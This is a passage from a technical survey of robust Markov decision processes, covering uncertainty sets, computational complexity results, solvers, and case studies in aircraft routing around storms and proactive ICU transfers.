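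If the limit were 0.6, the opponent could move 0.3 of the probability. The best state has only 0.2, so the remaining 0.1 would come from the middle state, and the expected value would fall to 2. Suilen and colleagues give the general procedure, in which the planner sorts the next states by value, adds half the limit to the worst state, and takes the same total from the others, starting with the best.

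An interval set instead gives each probability its own range. With a margin of 0.1 on each, the lower limits are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, which leaves 0.3 to distribute. The worst state gets 0.2, which brings it to its upper limit of 0.4, and the middle state gets the remaining 0.1. The result is again 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, with an expected value of 3.5.

The two kinds of set give different results when there are more next states. Suppose there are ten, each with a probability of 0.1. A margin of 0.1 on each probability lets the opponent reduce those of the five best states to zero and double those of the five worst, moving 0.5 in total, while a total-change limit of 0.2 still allows only 0.1. Nilim and El Ghaoui object to interval sets because errors rarely all take their most harmful values at once, so intervals can represent statistical uncertainty poorly and lead to very conservative policies.

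They prefer sets based on relative entropy, which measures how far a distribution p is from a reference distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s′) log(p(s′)/q(s′))

A relative-entropy set contains every p for which D(p‖q) is below a limit. The opponent does best by multiplying each nominal probability by exp(−v(s′)/t) and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Only t is unknown, and a smaller t shifts more probability towards bad states. The planner finds t by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

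A likelihood set uses the same measure with the two distributions swapped, so D(q‖p) must stay below the limit. Bisection also works for this set.

| Uncertainty set | Worst probabilities | Expected value | Work per inner problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 4.5 | One pass through the next states |
| Interval, margin 0.1 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 3.5 | One sort and one pass |
| Total change, limit 0.2 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 3.5 | One sort and one pass |
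| Relative entropy, limit 0.05 | 0.114, 0.453, 0.433 | 3.41 | One pass per halving |
| Likelihood, limit 0.05 | 0.124, 0.435, 0.441 | 3.41 | One pass per halving |

If rewards do not depend on the next state, the order of the next states is the same for every action, so the planner can sort them once per sweep. Sorting 1,000 states takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, while an ordinary sweep with 10 actions takes about ten million operations. Interval and total-change sets therefore add very little computation.

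With bisection, twenty halvings narrow the range by a factor of about a million, so a sweep might take about twenty times as long as an ordinary one. The number of halvings grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that, for a problem with N stages and an allowed error of ε, robustness multiplies the computation by a factor on the order of log(N/ε). Their closing remarks give a larger factor, N log(1/ε), but their analysis supports the smaller one.

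They also consider a finite list of K scenarios for each state and action. The planner tries each scenario in turn, which takes K times as long. For a set defined by arbitrary linear constraints, each inner problem is a linear program, and they advise against such sets partly because of the extra computation.

### Building the sets from past weather

The planner first counts transitions in past data. In the aircraft example, a storm persisted in 80 of 100 cases and cleared in 20. A storm formed in 25 of 100 cases that started with clear weather. These frequencies are the nominal probabilities, which make the observed counts as likely as possible.

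The likelihood set includes all probabilities whose log-likelihood, given the counts, is close enough to the maximum. Nilim and colleagues choose the cut-off from a chi-squared distribution so that the set contains the true model with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This approximation works well for large samples.

The transition matrix here has two unknown probabilities, and the 95% rule includes all values whose log-likelihood is within 3.0 of the maximum. The chance that a storm persists can then range from about 0.69 to 0.89, and the chance that one forms from about 0.16 to 0.36. With ten times as many observations and the same frequencies, the range for storm formation would narrow to about 0.22 to 0.28.

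Treating the rows independently makes the set larger than the data require. Each row's log-likelihood can fall the full 3.0 below its maximum, so the opponent can push both probabilities to their limits at once. The log-likelihood of that combination is 6.0 below the maximum, which is outside the original 95% region.

In the three-state example, the allowance for one row is again 3.0. Dividing this by the number of observations gives the limit on D(q‖p), so a limit of 0.05 corresponds to 60 observations.

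The direction in which the planner measures relative entropy changes how much probability the opponent can give to events that have never occurred. With D(p‖q), a next state missing from the data has a nominal probability of zero, which the opponent cannot raise. With D(q‖p), the opponent can give such a state a probability of up to 4.9% after 60 observations. A likelihood set uses D(q‖p), so it allows for rare disasters that a short record would miss, if the planner has listed them as possible states. Nilim and El Ghaoui also show how to add expert knowledge by treating it as extra counts.

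Grand-Clément points out that if the uncertainty set has a 95% probability of containing the true model, there is at least a 95% probability that the robust policy's true expected return is no lower than its worst-case value. This holds only if the past data come from the same process as the future, and storm counts from one season may be of little use for predicting those in another.

### An opponent who can change the model

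The statistical argument assumes that there is one true transition matrix, which the planner does not know. Under this assumption, the opponent picks one matrix at the start and keeps it. In the robust Bellman equation, however, the opponent chooses again at every step. Suilen and colleagues, using Iyengar's terms, call the first case static uncertainty and the second dynamic uncertainty.

A two-day example shows that the two opponents can produce different worst cases. A machine earns 1 on each day it runs. It runs on the first day, and after each day it continues to the next with probability p, which may be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. If it is still going after the second day, the owner pays 1 to dismantle it. If p stays the same, the expected total is 1 + p − p², which an opponent who must keep p fixed can reduce to 1.24. An opponent who can change p will choose 0.4 after the first day,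 to make the second payment less likely, and 0.6 after the second, to make the dismantling cost more likely. The expected total is then 1 + 0.4 − 0.24 = 1.16.

Nilim and El Ghaoui build their uncertainty sets on the assumption of a fixed model, but they plan against an opponent that can change the model between stages, because the fixed version seems hard to solve over a finite number of stages. The resulting guarantee is still valid, since the opponent can choose to keep the same model, but it may be more pessimistic than necessary.

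In discounted problems with infinitely many stages, the difference between a fixed and a changing model disappears if the sets of possible transition probabilities are independent. Once the agent fixes a stationary policy, the opponent faces an ordinary MDP whose "actions" are the possible transition probabilities. The best policy in such an MDP needs no memory, so the opponent gains nothing by changing the model. For discounted problems with finitely many stages, Nilim and El Ghaoui prove that the difference shrinks towards zero as the number of stages grows.

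A flight with three or four weather updates is too short for that result to help much. But the changing opponent may be more realistic here, since the chance that a storm forms can differ from one quarter-hour to the next.

### Delays and running times

Nilim and colleagues compared three ways of routing the aircraft. Avoiding the zone completely caused a delay of 51.5% of the direct flight. A planner that used the estimated probabilities had an expected delay of 8.02% when those estimates were exactly right. With no uncertainty in the model, the robust planner gave the same result.

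When the probabilities were uncertain, the nominal policy's delay was at least 25.1%. The robust policy had "almost 10% less delay", which probably means percentage points, because Nilim and colleagues use them to compare with the traditional route. Its delay would then be about 15%. Both policies therefore caused much less delay than avoiding the zone, and most of the improvement came from planning with probabilities at all.

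Nilim and colleagues do not say how large the uncertainty set was for these figures, and the simplified flight suggests that its size matters a great deal. If there is no storm now and the aircraft may choose any initial heading, the best heading is about 12 degrees away from the direct route with the estimated probability of 0.25, and about 19 degrees away with 0.36, the worst probability in the 95% set. The robust heading lowers the worst-case expected delay only from 22.1% to 21.9%, and it raises the expected delay from 15.5% to 15.9% if the estimate is right. A gain of 10 percentage points presumably needs a larger set, or comes from later weather changes that the simplified flight leaves out.

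The comparison also covers only one route and one storm, in a simplified scenario that does not use recorded weather. Nilim and colleagues do not report the robust policy's delay when the estimates are correct, so their results do not show how much delay the protection adds in that case.

The robust policy still minimises an average. In the simplified flight, its heading delays the aircraft by about 3% if the zone is clear and 55% if it is stormy.

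The nominal planner took 3.83 seconds and the robust one 8.32 seconds, about 2.2 times as long. This is more than the "practically no extra computing cost" that Nilim and El Ghaoui promise, but it is fast enough for updates every 15 minutes. Gehring and Precup's objection about computation is therefore weak for independent sets with an easy inner problem.

The number of storms is a bigger obstacle. Each storm can be present or absent, so ten storms give 1,024 weather states, and each additional storm doubles that number. Nilim and colleagues consider about ten storms manageable and sufficient for most realistic situations. This growth also affects the nominal planner. It leaves less data for each of the 1,024 rows, because each row needs its own counts unless the planner assumes that the storms develop independently.

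### Recovering the nominal values

Robust dynamic programming computes the robust value function, which does not show the nominal expected return or how much was deducted from it for uncertainty. In the three-state example, a nominal value of 4.5 and a total-change limit of 0.2 gave a robust value of 3.5. An action with a value of 3.5 and no uncertainty would have the same robust value. Gehring and Precup's second objection is correct in this sense.

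The aircraft example does not give the robust policy's delay when the estimated storm probabilities are correct, but a planner who has kept the nominal model can easily calculate it. Once the robust policy is fixed, the ordinary Bellman equation has no maximum or minimum, so the planner can find the policy's values under the nominal model by solving a system of linear equations.

This evaluation gives the nominal value of the robust policy, which may be lower than the best value attainable under the nominal model. To measure the return lost through caution, the planner also has to solve the nominal problem, which took under four seconds for the aircraft. An agent that learns from experience without a model cannot do these calculations and would have to learn the ordinary values alongside the robust ones.

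## Which kinds of model uncertainty can be handled efficiently

The aircraft planner was fast because it assumed that its opponent chose the probabilities for each state and action separately. In the fishing-boat example, the same assumption lowered the skipper's guarantee from 0.33 to 0.27. In the full version of the example in Grand-Clément's notes, where p can be anything from 0 to 1, it leaves the skipper with no guarantee.

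Always sailing north catches nothing if p = 0, and always sailing south catches nothing if p = 1. Choosing by coin toss finds the shoal on half of all trips, whatever p is. With independent uncertainty sets, the opponent can set the chance of a catch to 0 in both grounds. Every policy then has a worst-case return of 0, so the planner has no reason to prefer one to another.

### Uncertainty tied within a state

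A planner can keep the link between north and south without linking anything else. The uncertainty set then contains combinations of probabilities for all the actions in a state, and the opponent still chooses separately for each state. Such a set is s-rectangular, while a set with a separate choice for every state and action is sa-rectangular.

*Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, distinguishes sa-rectangular from s-rectangular uncertainty by when an opponent chooses the transition probabilities. In the sa-rectangular case, the opponent chooses after seeing the agent's action. In the s-rectangular case, the opponent knows how likely the agent is to take each action, but chooses before the agent draws one. Randomising can therefore help the agent only in the s-rectangular case.

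Suppose two actions can each lead to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. The estimated probability of the good state is 0.6 for action A and 0.5 for action B. The opponent may move a total of 0.2 of probability from the good state to the bad one, divided between the two actions in any way. If the agent always takes A, the opponent applies the full 0.2 to A and lowers the expected value from 6 to 4. Always taking B guarantees only 3. An agent that tosses a fair coin has an expected value of 5.5 before the opponent acts and loses only 1, because it takes each action half the time, so it is guaranteed 4.5.

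Ho and colleagues compute such values by bisection. The planner guesses a value and works out how much probability the opponent would have to move to bring every action down to it. A value of 5 requires moving 0.1, which is within the budget, so the true value is lower. A value of 4 requires 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, and the total of 0.3 is over the budget, so the true value is higher. A value of 4.5 requires 0.15 and 0.05, which add up to exactly the budget of 0.2, so 4.5 is the true value. For total-change sets, known as L1 sets, update time grows almost in proportion to the number of states and actions. With a general linear-programming method, it grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of states.

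The best policy can require choosing actions with irrational probabilities. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) gives an example with γ = 0.5, in which an agent tries to reach a winning state, with a reward of 1 at every step, and avoid a losing state, with no reward. The agent can't leave either state. An opponent chooses between two sets of transitions, or a mix of them. In the first, action a leads to the losing state and b to the winning one. In the second, a leads to the winning state and b back to the start.

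Always choosing the same action guarantees nothing, because a may lead to the losing state and b may keep the agent at the start forever. The best policy chooses a with probability √2 − 1, or about 0.41, and guarantees 2 − √2, or about 0.59. This solution is irrational even though all the numbers in the problem are rational. A linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution always has a rational one, so no such program can represent this policy exactly.

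A randomised policy without memory is sure to be optimal only if the uncertainty set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Suppose the skipper knows that the shoal never moves, so p is either 0 or 1. One trip then reveals where the fish are. A skipper who tosses a coin for the first trip and uses that trip's result afterwards guarantees a return of 0.42, compared with 0.33 for tossing a coin every time. If p could also be 0.5, past trips would not help the skipper in the worst case, and the guarantee would fall to 0.33.

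### Uncertainty shared between states

In 2013, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that a form of the robust Bellman equation still holds when the opponent chooses transition probabilities separately for each state, as Grand-Clément, Si and Wang recount in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024). If the uncertainty set is also convex and includes its boundary, some optimal policy needs no memory, and value iteration approximates it efficiently.

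Robust Markov decision processes are provably much harder to solve when errors in different states can be linked. Even finding the worst case for one given policy is then strongly NP-hard, and the best policy may need memory. This difficulty matters even to people who only want to compare existing policies, such as two sets of guidelines for colorectal cancer screening.

A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. An MDP has several pairs of gates, each with its own unknown number pᵢ between 0 and 1. Chance decides which pair the agent faces, and the agent has no choices to make. It passes the first gate with probability pᵢ and then the second with probability 1 − pᵢ, and receives a reward of 1 if it passes both.

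The expected reward from a pair is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is zero only if pᵢ is 0 or 1. The total is therefore zero only if the opponent sets every pᵢ to 0 (false) or 1 (true). Linear constraints on the uncertainty set can express logical clauses. For example, "x₂ or not x₄ or x₅" becomes p₂ + (1 − p₄) + p₅ ≥ 1. The worst-case reward is zero exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause, so an efficient way to calculate it would also solve 3-satisfiability.

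Dynamic programming gives wrong answers when states share an unknown probability. Suppose a run starts in one of two states with equal probability. The first state gives a reward of 1 with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so the expected reward is 0.5 whatever p is. The robust Bellman equation uses the worst p for each state separately, 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and gives a value of 0.

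Grand-Clément, Si and Wang turned this observation into a general test. The robust Bellman equation gives the correct worst case only if a single model in the set is the worst for every state. Such a model always exists if the opponent chooses separately for each state. They prove that s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets are the only ones that meet this condition for all possible rewards.

Some other uncertainty sets also allow dynamic programming if rewards do not depend on the next state. These include factor models, in which a few shared factors drive all the transitions. But for any of these sets, the planner can construct a rectangular set that gives every policy the same worst-case value. Grand-Clément and colleagues therefore conclude that these sets do not assess policies differently from rectangular ones. A planner who wants links between states to change the result has to give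 up dynamic programming.

### Exact solutions by policy iteration

Value iteration approximates the robust value function to any accuracy, but an efficient method for finding the exact values came much later. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, point out that an approximation within a fixed margin may have a large relative error. An error of 0.01 is small if the true value is 10, but large if the true value is 0.005.

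The usual exact method is robust policy iteration, which computes the current policy's worst-case value in every state, then switches each state to the action that looks best under those values. It repeats both steps until no switch improves the policy.

Zhong and Ye bound the number of rounds with an argument that Ye had used for ordinary MDPs. Each round multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ. Let g be the loss from the worst action that the current policy uses, measured with the optimal values. After T rounds, where T is the smallest number for which γᵀ is below (1 − γ)/2, the largest error is less than g/2. A policy that used that action would have an error of at least g, so no policy from then on can use it.

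With S states and A state-action pairs, at most A − S actions can disappear in this way, so the method needs at most (A − S)T rounds. T is 3 for γ = 0.5, 29 for γ = 0.9 and 528 for γ = 0.99. The bound does not depend on how many digits the rewards or probabilities have.

Each round also requires finding the worst case for the current policy. This means solving another MDP, in which the opponent's actions are the corners of the uncertainty sets. An interval set can have a huge number of corners. With 20 next states, each with a probability of 0.05 and a margin of 0.01, every corner raises ten probabilities and lowers the other ten, so there are 184,756 corners. According to Asadi and colleagues, this invalidates a 2021 claim by Behzadian and colleagues of a polynomial-time algorithm, because the claim relied on a translation into a game that adds an action for every corner.

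Asadi and colleagues proved that robust policy iteration runs in strongly polynomial time when the opponent chooses separately for each state and action, the discount factor is fixed, and the uncertainty sets are L∞ sets, which are interval sets with the same margin for every next state.

Zhong and Ye's later proof uses the fact that the worst probabilities in an interval set depend only on how the next states rank by value. Once the estimated values are in the right order, the opponent's next reply is exact. Any remaining error comes from states in the wrong order, and the differences between their true values limit its size. That limit at least halves every T rounds, so the number of rounds depends on how many different sizes the differences can have, counting sizes between consecutive powers of two as the same.

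The differences between S numbers have at most 2S − 3 such sizes. For example, the six differences between 0, 1, 100 and 10,000 have only three sizes, near 1, 100 and 10,000. Four numbers can never give more than five sizes, however many digits they have. Asadi and colleagues used a related result about sums and differences of numbers. Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, independently found a stronger version of it shortly afterwards.

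A follow-up, *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* (2026), also gives strongly polynomial bounds for L1 sets and shows why problems with other sets may be harder to solve exactly. An L2 set limits the square root of the sum of squared changes. In the earlier example with next states worth 10, 5 and 0, an L2 limit of 0.1 lowers the expected value from 4.5 to 4.5 − 0.1 × √50, or about 3.79. Exact values can therefore involve sums of many roots, and comparing such a sum with a threshold may require great precision. The general Lp problem is at least as hard as these comparisons, but the paper's upper bound does not match this lower bound.

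Zhong and Ye improved the bounds for L1 and L∞ sets to a multiple of

(A − S + 1)(S⁴ + AS)

arithmetic operations and comparisons, for a fixed discount factor and fixed rewards. The same bound covers all interval sets, including those with a different margin for each next state. They also proved a larger bound, with S⁷ in place of S⁴ and an extra logarithm, for weighted L1 sets and Wasserstein sets. A Wasserstein set takes into account how far the opponent moves probability, so confusing two similar states costs less of the budget than confusing two very different ones.

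These bounds do not predict actual running time. For 1,000 states with 10 actions each, the formula for interval sets gives a bound of about 9 × 10¹⁵, while a thousand sweeps of ordinary value iteration take about 10¹⁰ operations. Value iteration is usually the better choice when a good approximation is enough.

### One linear program

An ordinary discounted MDP can be solved as a linear program. If an adversary chooses the transition probabilities, the usual constraints are no longer linear, because they contain products of unknown probabilities and unknown values.

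Zhong and Ye avoid this by writing a full run of robust policy iteration as a single linear program. Each round has its own variables for the values, the opponent's reply and the next policy. The objective gives earlier steps much larger weights than later ones, so an optimal solution carries out the steps in the right order. The last round contains the exact robust values and all the optimal policies that need no memory.

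The construction works for any sa-rectangular set that the planner can describe with linear constraints, and it also allows uncertain rewards. At a fixed discount factor, the size of the program is polynomial but still far too large for most practical uses. With 10,000 state-action pairs and γ = 0.99, the program would contain more than five million rounds.

Suilen and Pérez (2026) had already shown in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* that such problems take polynomial time at a fixed discount factor if the rewards are known. They use robust policy iteration and evaluate each policy with a small linear program. Their method was not strongly polynomial because no strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming existed at the time.

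In October 2026, Zhong and Ye proved that a strongly polynomial algorithm for their whole class of robust MDPs would yield one for linear programming in general. Their proof uses only one state and one action, and the opponent chooses the reward by solving a linear program.

OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming followed in November. Because Zhong and Ye's linear program can be built in strongly polynomial time, the new algorithm solves every robust MDP in their class in strongly polynomial time at a fixed discount factor. This result does not extend to all s-rectangular sets, because robust MDPs with such sets can have irrational solutions.

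### Discount factors close to 1

Linear programming solves ordinary MDPs in polynomial time even when the discount factor γ is part of the input. The robust results are weaker because the number of rounds, T, grows as γ approaches 1. For example, γ = 1 − 2⁻³⁰ can be written in 30 binary digits, but T is then about 23 billion. An algorithm can therefore be polynomial for each fixed γ without being polynomial when γ is part of the input.

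For this harder version, Suilen and Pérez asked whether any policy guarantees at least a given value. With sa-rectangular sets and linear constraints, the problem is in NP because some optimal policy is always deterministic and short enough to write down, and a computer can check a proposed policy with one linear program. For convex s-rectangular sets with linear constraints, they prove only that the problem is in PSPACE. The best policy may contain irrational probabilities such as √2 − 1, so it can't always be written as a list of fractions for a computer to check.

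They also prove that the problem is at least as hard as solving parity games, even for sa-rectangular sets. In a parity game, two players move a token forever around a finite network of numbered points. Each point belongs to one player, who chooses where the token goes next when it lands there. One player wins if the highest number that recurs infinitely often is even, and the other wins if it is odd.

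A robust MDP can represent both players' choices. At the agent's points, the agent chooses an action. At the opponent's points, the uncertainty set contains every distribution over the possible next points, so the opponent can choose any of them. The full proof first turns the parity game into a game with discounted rewards, whose discount factor is part of the input.

The fastest general algorithms for parity games take quasi-polynomial time, which grows somewhat faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. In October 2026, Zhong and Ye called the existence of a polynomial-time algorithm an open question. Applying the new linear programming algorithm to their construction doesn't answer the question, because their linear program becomes too large as γ approaches 1.

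Gehring and Precup's objection about computation therefore partly holds even for sa-rectangular sets. If the discount factor is part of the input, planners have a polynomial-time algorithm for maximising average reward but not for maximising worst-case reward. This difference matters much less at the discount factors most applications use.

### Following the gradient of the worst case

Dynamic programming does not work for a general uncertainty set, so several researchers turned to subgradient descent. This method finds the worst model for the current policy, changes the policy slightly to do better in that model, and repeats. It works on any set for which the planner can find the worst model, such as a short list of complete models. Several papers claimed that it always reaches a nearly optimal policy within a number of updates proportional to 1/ε⁴, where ε is the allowed error.

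*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) refuted these claims, including one from an earlier paper by Kitamura. Its counterexample has three states, two actions and two possible models, and the agent minimises cost with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Always taking the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, compared with 0.505 for always taking the second, but descent that starts at the worse policy stays close to it.

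The following arrangement has the same costs and shows how this can happen. Runs start in state 1 or state 2 with probability 0.45 each, and otherwise in a third state where each visit costs 1. In one model, the actions have these effects:

| State | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | Stay | Go to the costly state |
| State 2 | Go to state 1 | Stay |
| Costly state | Go to state 2 | Go to state 2 |

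In the other model, states 1 and 2 swap roles. If the agent always takes the second action, it visits the costly state at most once and then stays somewhere safe. If it always takes the first action, it avoids the costly state unless it starts there.

Small steps from the worse policy towards the better one raise the worst-case cost. If the agent takes the first action in state 2 with probability 0.01, the cost in the second model falls from 0.505 to 0.5046. But in the first model, the agent occasionally leaves its safe place and passes through the costly state again, so the cost rises to 0.577. The same happens with the models reversed if the agent changes its behaviour in state 1. To benefit, it would have to make a large change in both states.

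Kitamura and colleagues also prove that finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard when the uncertainty is a finite list of complete models. Finding the worst model for a given policy is easy, though, because the planner only has to evaluate the policy in each one. Planning is much easier with the finite lists that Nilim and El Ghaoui considered for aircraft, because there the opponent picks a scenario separately for each state and action.

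Subgradient descent does work under two further conditions. Runs must be able to start in every state, and each policy must have either a unique worst model or a robust value for each state and action that satisfies a Bellman equation. Sa-rectangular sets meet the second condition. Kitamura and colleagues list the question as open for s-rectangular sets, although dynamic programming already solves those problems.

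### A single budget for the whole model

A single budget for all the errors in the model would stop the opponent from pushing every probability to its limit at once. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies uncertainty sets with this kind of budget. With an L2 budget, the possible errors form a ball, while separate limits form a box around it. The ball leaves out the corners of the box, where every error is at its limit.

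In two dimensions, the ball fills 79% of the smallest box that contains it. In ten dimensions, it fills only 0.25%. A planner that separates the errors uses the box instead of the ball, so these percentages show how many additional models it allows, though not how much lower the worst-case return becomes.

Kumar and colleagues argue that the general NP-hardness proof does not apply to these sets, because it needs many linear constraints to encode a hard problem, as in the example with gates, while a ball has only one limit on its size. They also split the ball into infinitely many sa-rectangular sets, each dividing the budget differently between states and actions. The worst case for the ball is the lowest of their worst cases.

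The worst-case return of a given policy is then its return under the nominal model minus a penalty. The penalty depends only on quantities that the planner can calculate from the nominal model, but finding the most damaging division of the budget is still an optimisation problem. Their method for solving it did much better than brute force in experiments. They call the problem "potentially tractable", which is weaker than a proof that evaluation takes polynomial time.

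Solving the problem also requires improving the policy, not only evaluating it. For this step, Kumar and colleagues rely on the general guarantee for gradient methods that Kitamura and colleagues later refuted. The guarantee could still hold for some of these sets, for example if each policy has a unique worst model.

### Solvers in practice

Ho and colleagues report that their methods for L1 sets were many orders of magnitude faster than robust value iteration with a commercial linear-programming solver. Part of the gain comes from evaluating each policy only approximately before improving it. Several natural versions of this idea can cycle forever on some problems, but theirs avoids this and converges at least as fast as value iteration is guaranteed to.

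*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2025) presents a solver that handles a million states in under a minute. It accepts uncertainty sets defined by intervals, L1 or L2 distance, or general linear constraints, with a separate set for each action. It treats the problem as a game but doesn't list all the opponent's possible moves, so it avoids enumerating the very large number of corners these sets can have. It bounds the remaining error throughout the calculation, so a user can stop once the result is accurate enough.

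The solver also works without discounting, for the long-run average reward, the total reward and the cost of reaching a goal. Meggendorfer and colleagues found it several orders of magnitude faster than existing tools. Computation is therefore rarely a good reason to ignore model uncertainty when the uncertainty sets are sa-rectangular. Gehring and Precup's objection is much stronger when the uncertainty links different states, as the table shows.

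| Uncertainty set | Cost of planning | Type of policy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sa-rectangular, with interval, L1 or Wasserstein sets and a fixed discount factor | Strongly polynomial | Deterministic, without memory |
| Sa-rectangular, with any linear constraints and a fixed discount factor | Strongly polynomial since November 2026 | Deterministic, without memory |
| Sa-rectangular, with any linear constraints and the discount factor as part of the input | In NP, and at least as hard as parity games | Deterministic, without memory |
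| S-rectangular and convex, with linear constraints | Polynomial for a near-optimal policy at a fixed discount factor; exact threshold problem in PSPACE | Randomised, without memory |
| Finite list of complete models | Easy to evaluate a policy, NP-hard to find a near-optimal one | May need randomisation and memory |
| One Lp budget for the whole model | General hardness proof does not apply, but no polynomial bound in Kumar and colleagues' argument | May need randomisation and memory |
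| Any convex set, with links between states | Strongly NP-hard even to evaluate one policy | May need randomisation and memory |

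## Deciding when to move patients to intensive care

Patients who suddenly deteriorate on a general ward tend to do worse than patients admitted directly to the intensive care unit (ICU). Moving patients before they deteriorate may save lives, but it takes up beds that sicker patients may need. In *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers*, Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2020) studied how sick a patient should be before an early transfer, and how the answer changes if the estimated chances of deterioration are slightly wrong.

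### Ten severity scores and one decision

Their data cover 296,381 stays at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California. They kept 174,632 of these, mostly by restricting the data to medical patients who came in through the emergency department. These patients were 67 years old on average, 14.2% entered the ICU at some point, and 3.2% died in hospital.

Every six hours, a computer program estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating within the next 12 hours. Grand-Clément and colleagues sorted these estimates into ten severity scores, which are the main states of their MDP. Scores 1 to 5 cover about 90% of patients, and each of the five highest scores covers about 2%.

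The agent decides every six hours whether to move the patient to the ICU or wait. A patient who waits may get a new score, recover and go home, die, or "crash", which leads to an emergency transfer. The MDP follows one patient and represents the scarcity of beds only through its rewards. Recovery is worth 5,000 on the ward, 3,800 after an early transfer and 3,200 after a crash. Death is worth between 200 and 600, and the discount factor is 0.95 per six hours. Grand-Clément and colleagues admit that such rewards are very hard to estimate and that the best policy depends heavily on them.

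The model uses a death rate of 47.6% after a crash and 0.09% after an early transfer, both estimated from the records. The difference between these rates overstates the benefit of moving a typical patient, because many patients moved early would never have crashed.

### Why the robust policy moves more patients

Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that some optimal policy moves every patient at or above a threshold score. The proof assumes that sicker patients have worse prospects when they leave the ward and are sufficiently less likely to still be there after six hours. Waiting then becomes less attractive as the score rises, while the reward for a transfer stays the same. So if a transfer is better than waiting at score 6, it is also better at scores 7 to 10.

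The robust policy's threshold is also provably never higher than the nominal policy's. This result holds because the model treats only the transition probabilities on the ward as uncertain, so planning pessimistically lowers the value of waiting and leaves the value of a transfer unchanged. If the benefit of intensive care were uncertain too, the robust policy might move fewer patients.

With the Kaiser data, the nominal policy moves patients with scores of 6 or higher to intensive care, and the robust policy moves those with scores of 5 or higher. Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that hospitals with uncertain estimates should be "slightly more aggressive" about moving patients. But many patients have a score of 5, so lowering the threshold by one point raises the share moved from 10.2% to 27.1%.

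The nominal and worst-case values are both easy to calculate for all 11 thresholds, including the one at which no patients are moved. Gehring and Precup's objections therefore matter little for this small model.

### Small errors in a simulated hospital

Grand-Clément and colleagues simulated the effects of these policies on mortality, length of stay and bed use, but did not try the policies on patients. Their simulated hospital has a limited number of ICU beds. If a patient crashes when the unit is full, the ICU patient closest to leaving goes back to the ward. With the estimated probabilities, 1.93% of simulated patients die on the ward, compared with 2.2% in the records.

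The model has 130 uncertain probabilities, one for each of 13 possible outcomes at each of ten scores. The data are plentiful, so the 95% confidence intervals are narrow, with margins of roughly 0.0001 to 0.001. Grand-Clément and colleagues compared 20 random sets of probabilities within these intervals with the worst cases from three uncertainty sets. One uncertainty set is sa-rectangular, and the other two assume that the scores share underlying causes.

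| Simulated change from the nominal result | Mortality | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 3.8% on average, 8.8% at most | 0.3% to 1.0% on average |
| Worst case, narrower shared-cause set | 18% to 23% higher | up to 2.5% longer |
| Worst case, wider shared-cause set | 40% to 50% higher | up to 5.0% longer |
| Worst case, sa-rectangular set | 40% to 50% higher | up to 5.0% longer |

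Such small errors matter because the risk of death in any six hours is also small. Patients who never enter the ICU stay for about 81 hours, so a death rate of 2.2% means a risk of about 0.0016 every six hours. Adding 0.0003 to that risk would raise mortality by about a fifth. Random errors partly cancel out, but in the worst case they all increase harm. A hospital that tests a policy only with random errors may therefore underestimate how badly the policy could perform.

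The worst cases in the table use the probabilities that are worst for the single-patient MDP. Grand-Clément and colleagues used the same probabilities in the hospital simulation, so another model in the set could be worse for the hospital as a whole.

A limit on ICU occupancy can reverse the advice to move more patients. Suppose that average occupancy must not exceed 72%. Under the nominal estimate, the hospital can use a threshold of 5, which has the lower mortality. In the worst case of the narrower shared-cause set, however, that threshold would raise occupancy to 74.0%. To stay below the limit even then, the hospital has to use a threshold of 6, which has a worst-case occupancy of 71.9%. The cautious choice therefore moves fewer patients, 10.2% instead of 27.1%.

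In the simulations, moving only the sickest 10% of patients lowered mortality and shortened stays without much increase in ICU occupancy, even in the worst cases. The same was true when patients had to queue for a bed. This policy uses a threshold of 6, the nominal choice in the single-patient model.

### The objection that robust policies are too conservative

Robust policies may give up reward under probable models to guard against improbable ones. Grand-Clément and colleagues concede that their worst cases may be unlikely, but argue that some of the worst-case values are "as likely as the nominal parameters" since they lie within the confidence intervals. This is wrong, because the nominal values fit the recorded counts best, and values near the edge of an interval fit them less well.

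The worst case in the sa-rectangular set is even harder to reconcile with the data. At all ten scores, it lowers the chance of recovery and raises the chance of death by the largest amounts allowed. It also implies, strangely, that moving patients with scores 8 to 10 early reduces ICU occupancy. Grand-Clément and colleagues consider such coordinated errors implausible and put more trust in the sets with shared causes.

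### Shared causes

A patient's age, genes and illness affect the chance of deterioration at every severity score. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, represent such common causes with a factor model:

P(s, a, s′) = u₁(s, a)w₁(s′) + … + uᵣ(s, a)wᵣ(s′)

Each factor wᵢ is a probability distribution over next states. The weights uᵢ are known and add up to 1 for each state and action. The opponent can change the factors, and each change affects every state where that factor has nonzero weight. The ICU study used eight factors for its ten scores. With seven factors, 10 of the 130 approximated probabilities fell outside their confidence intervals.

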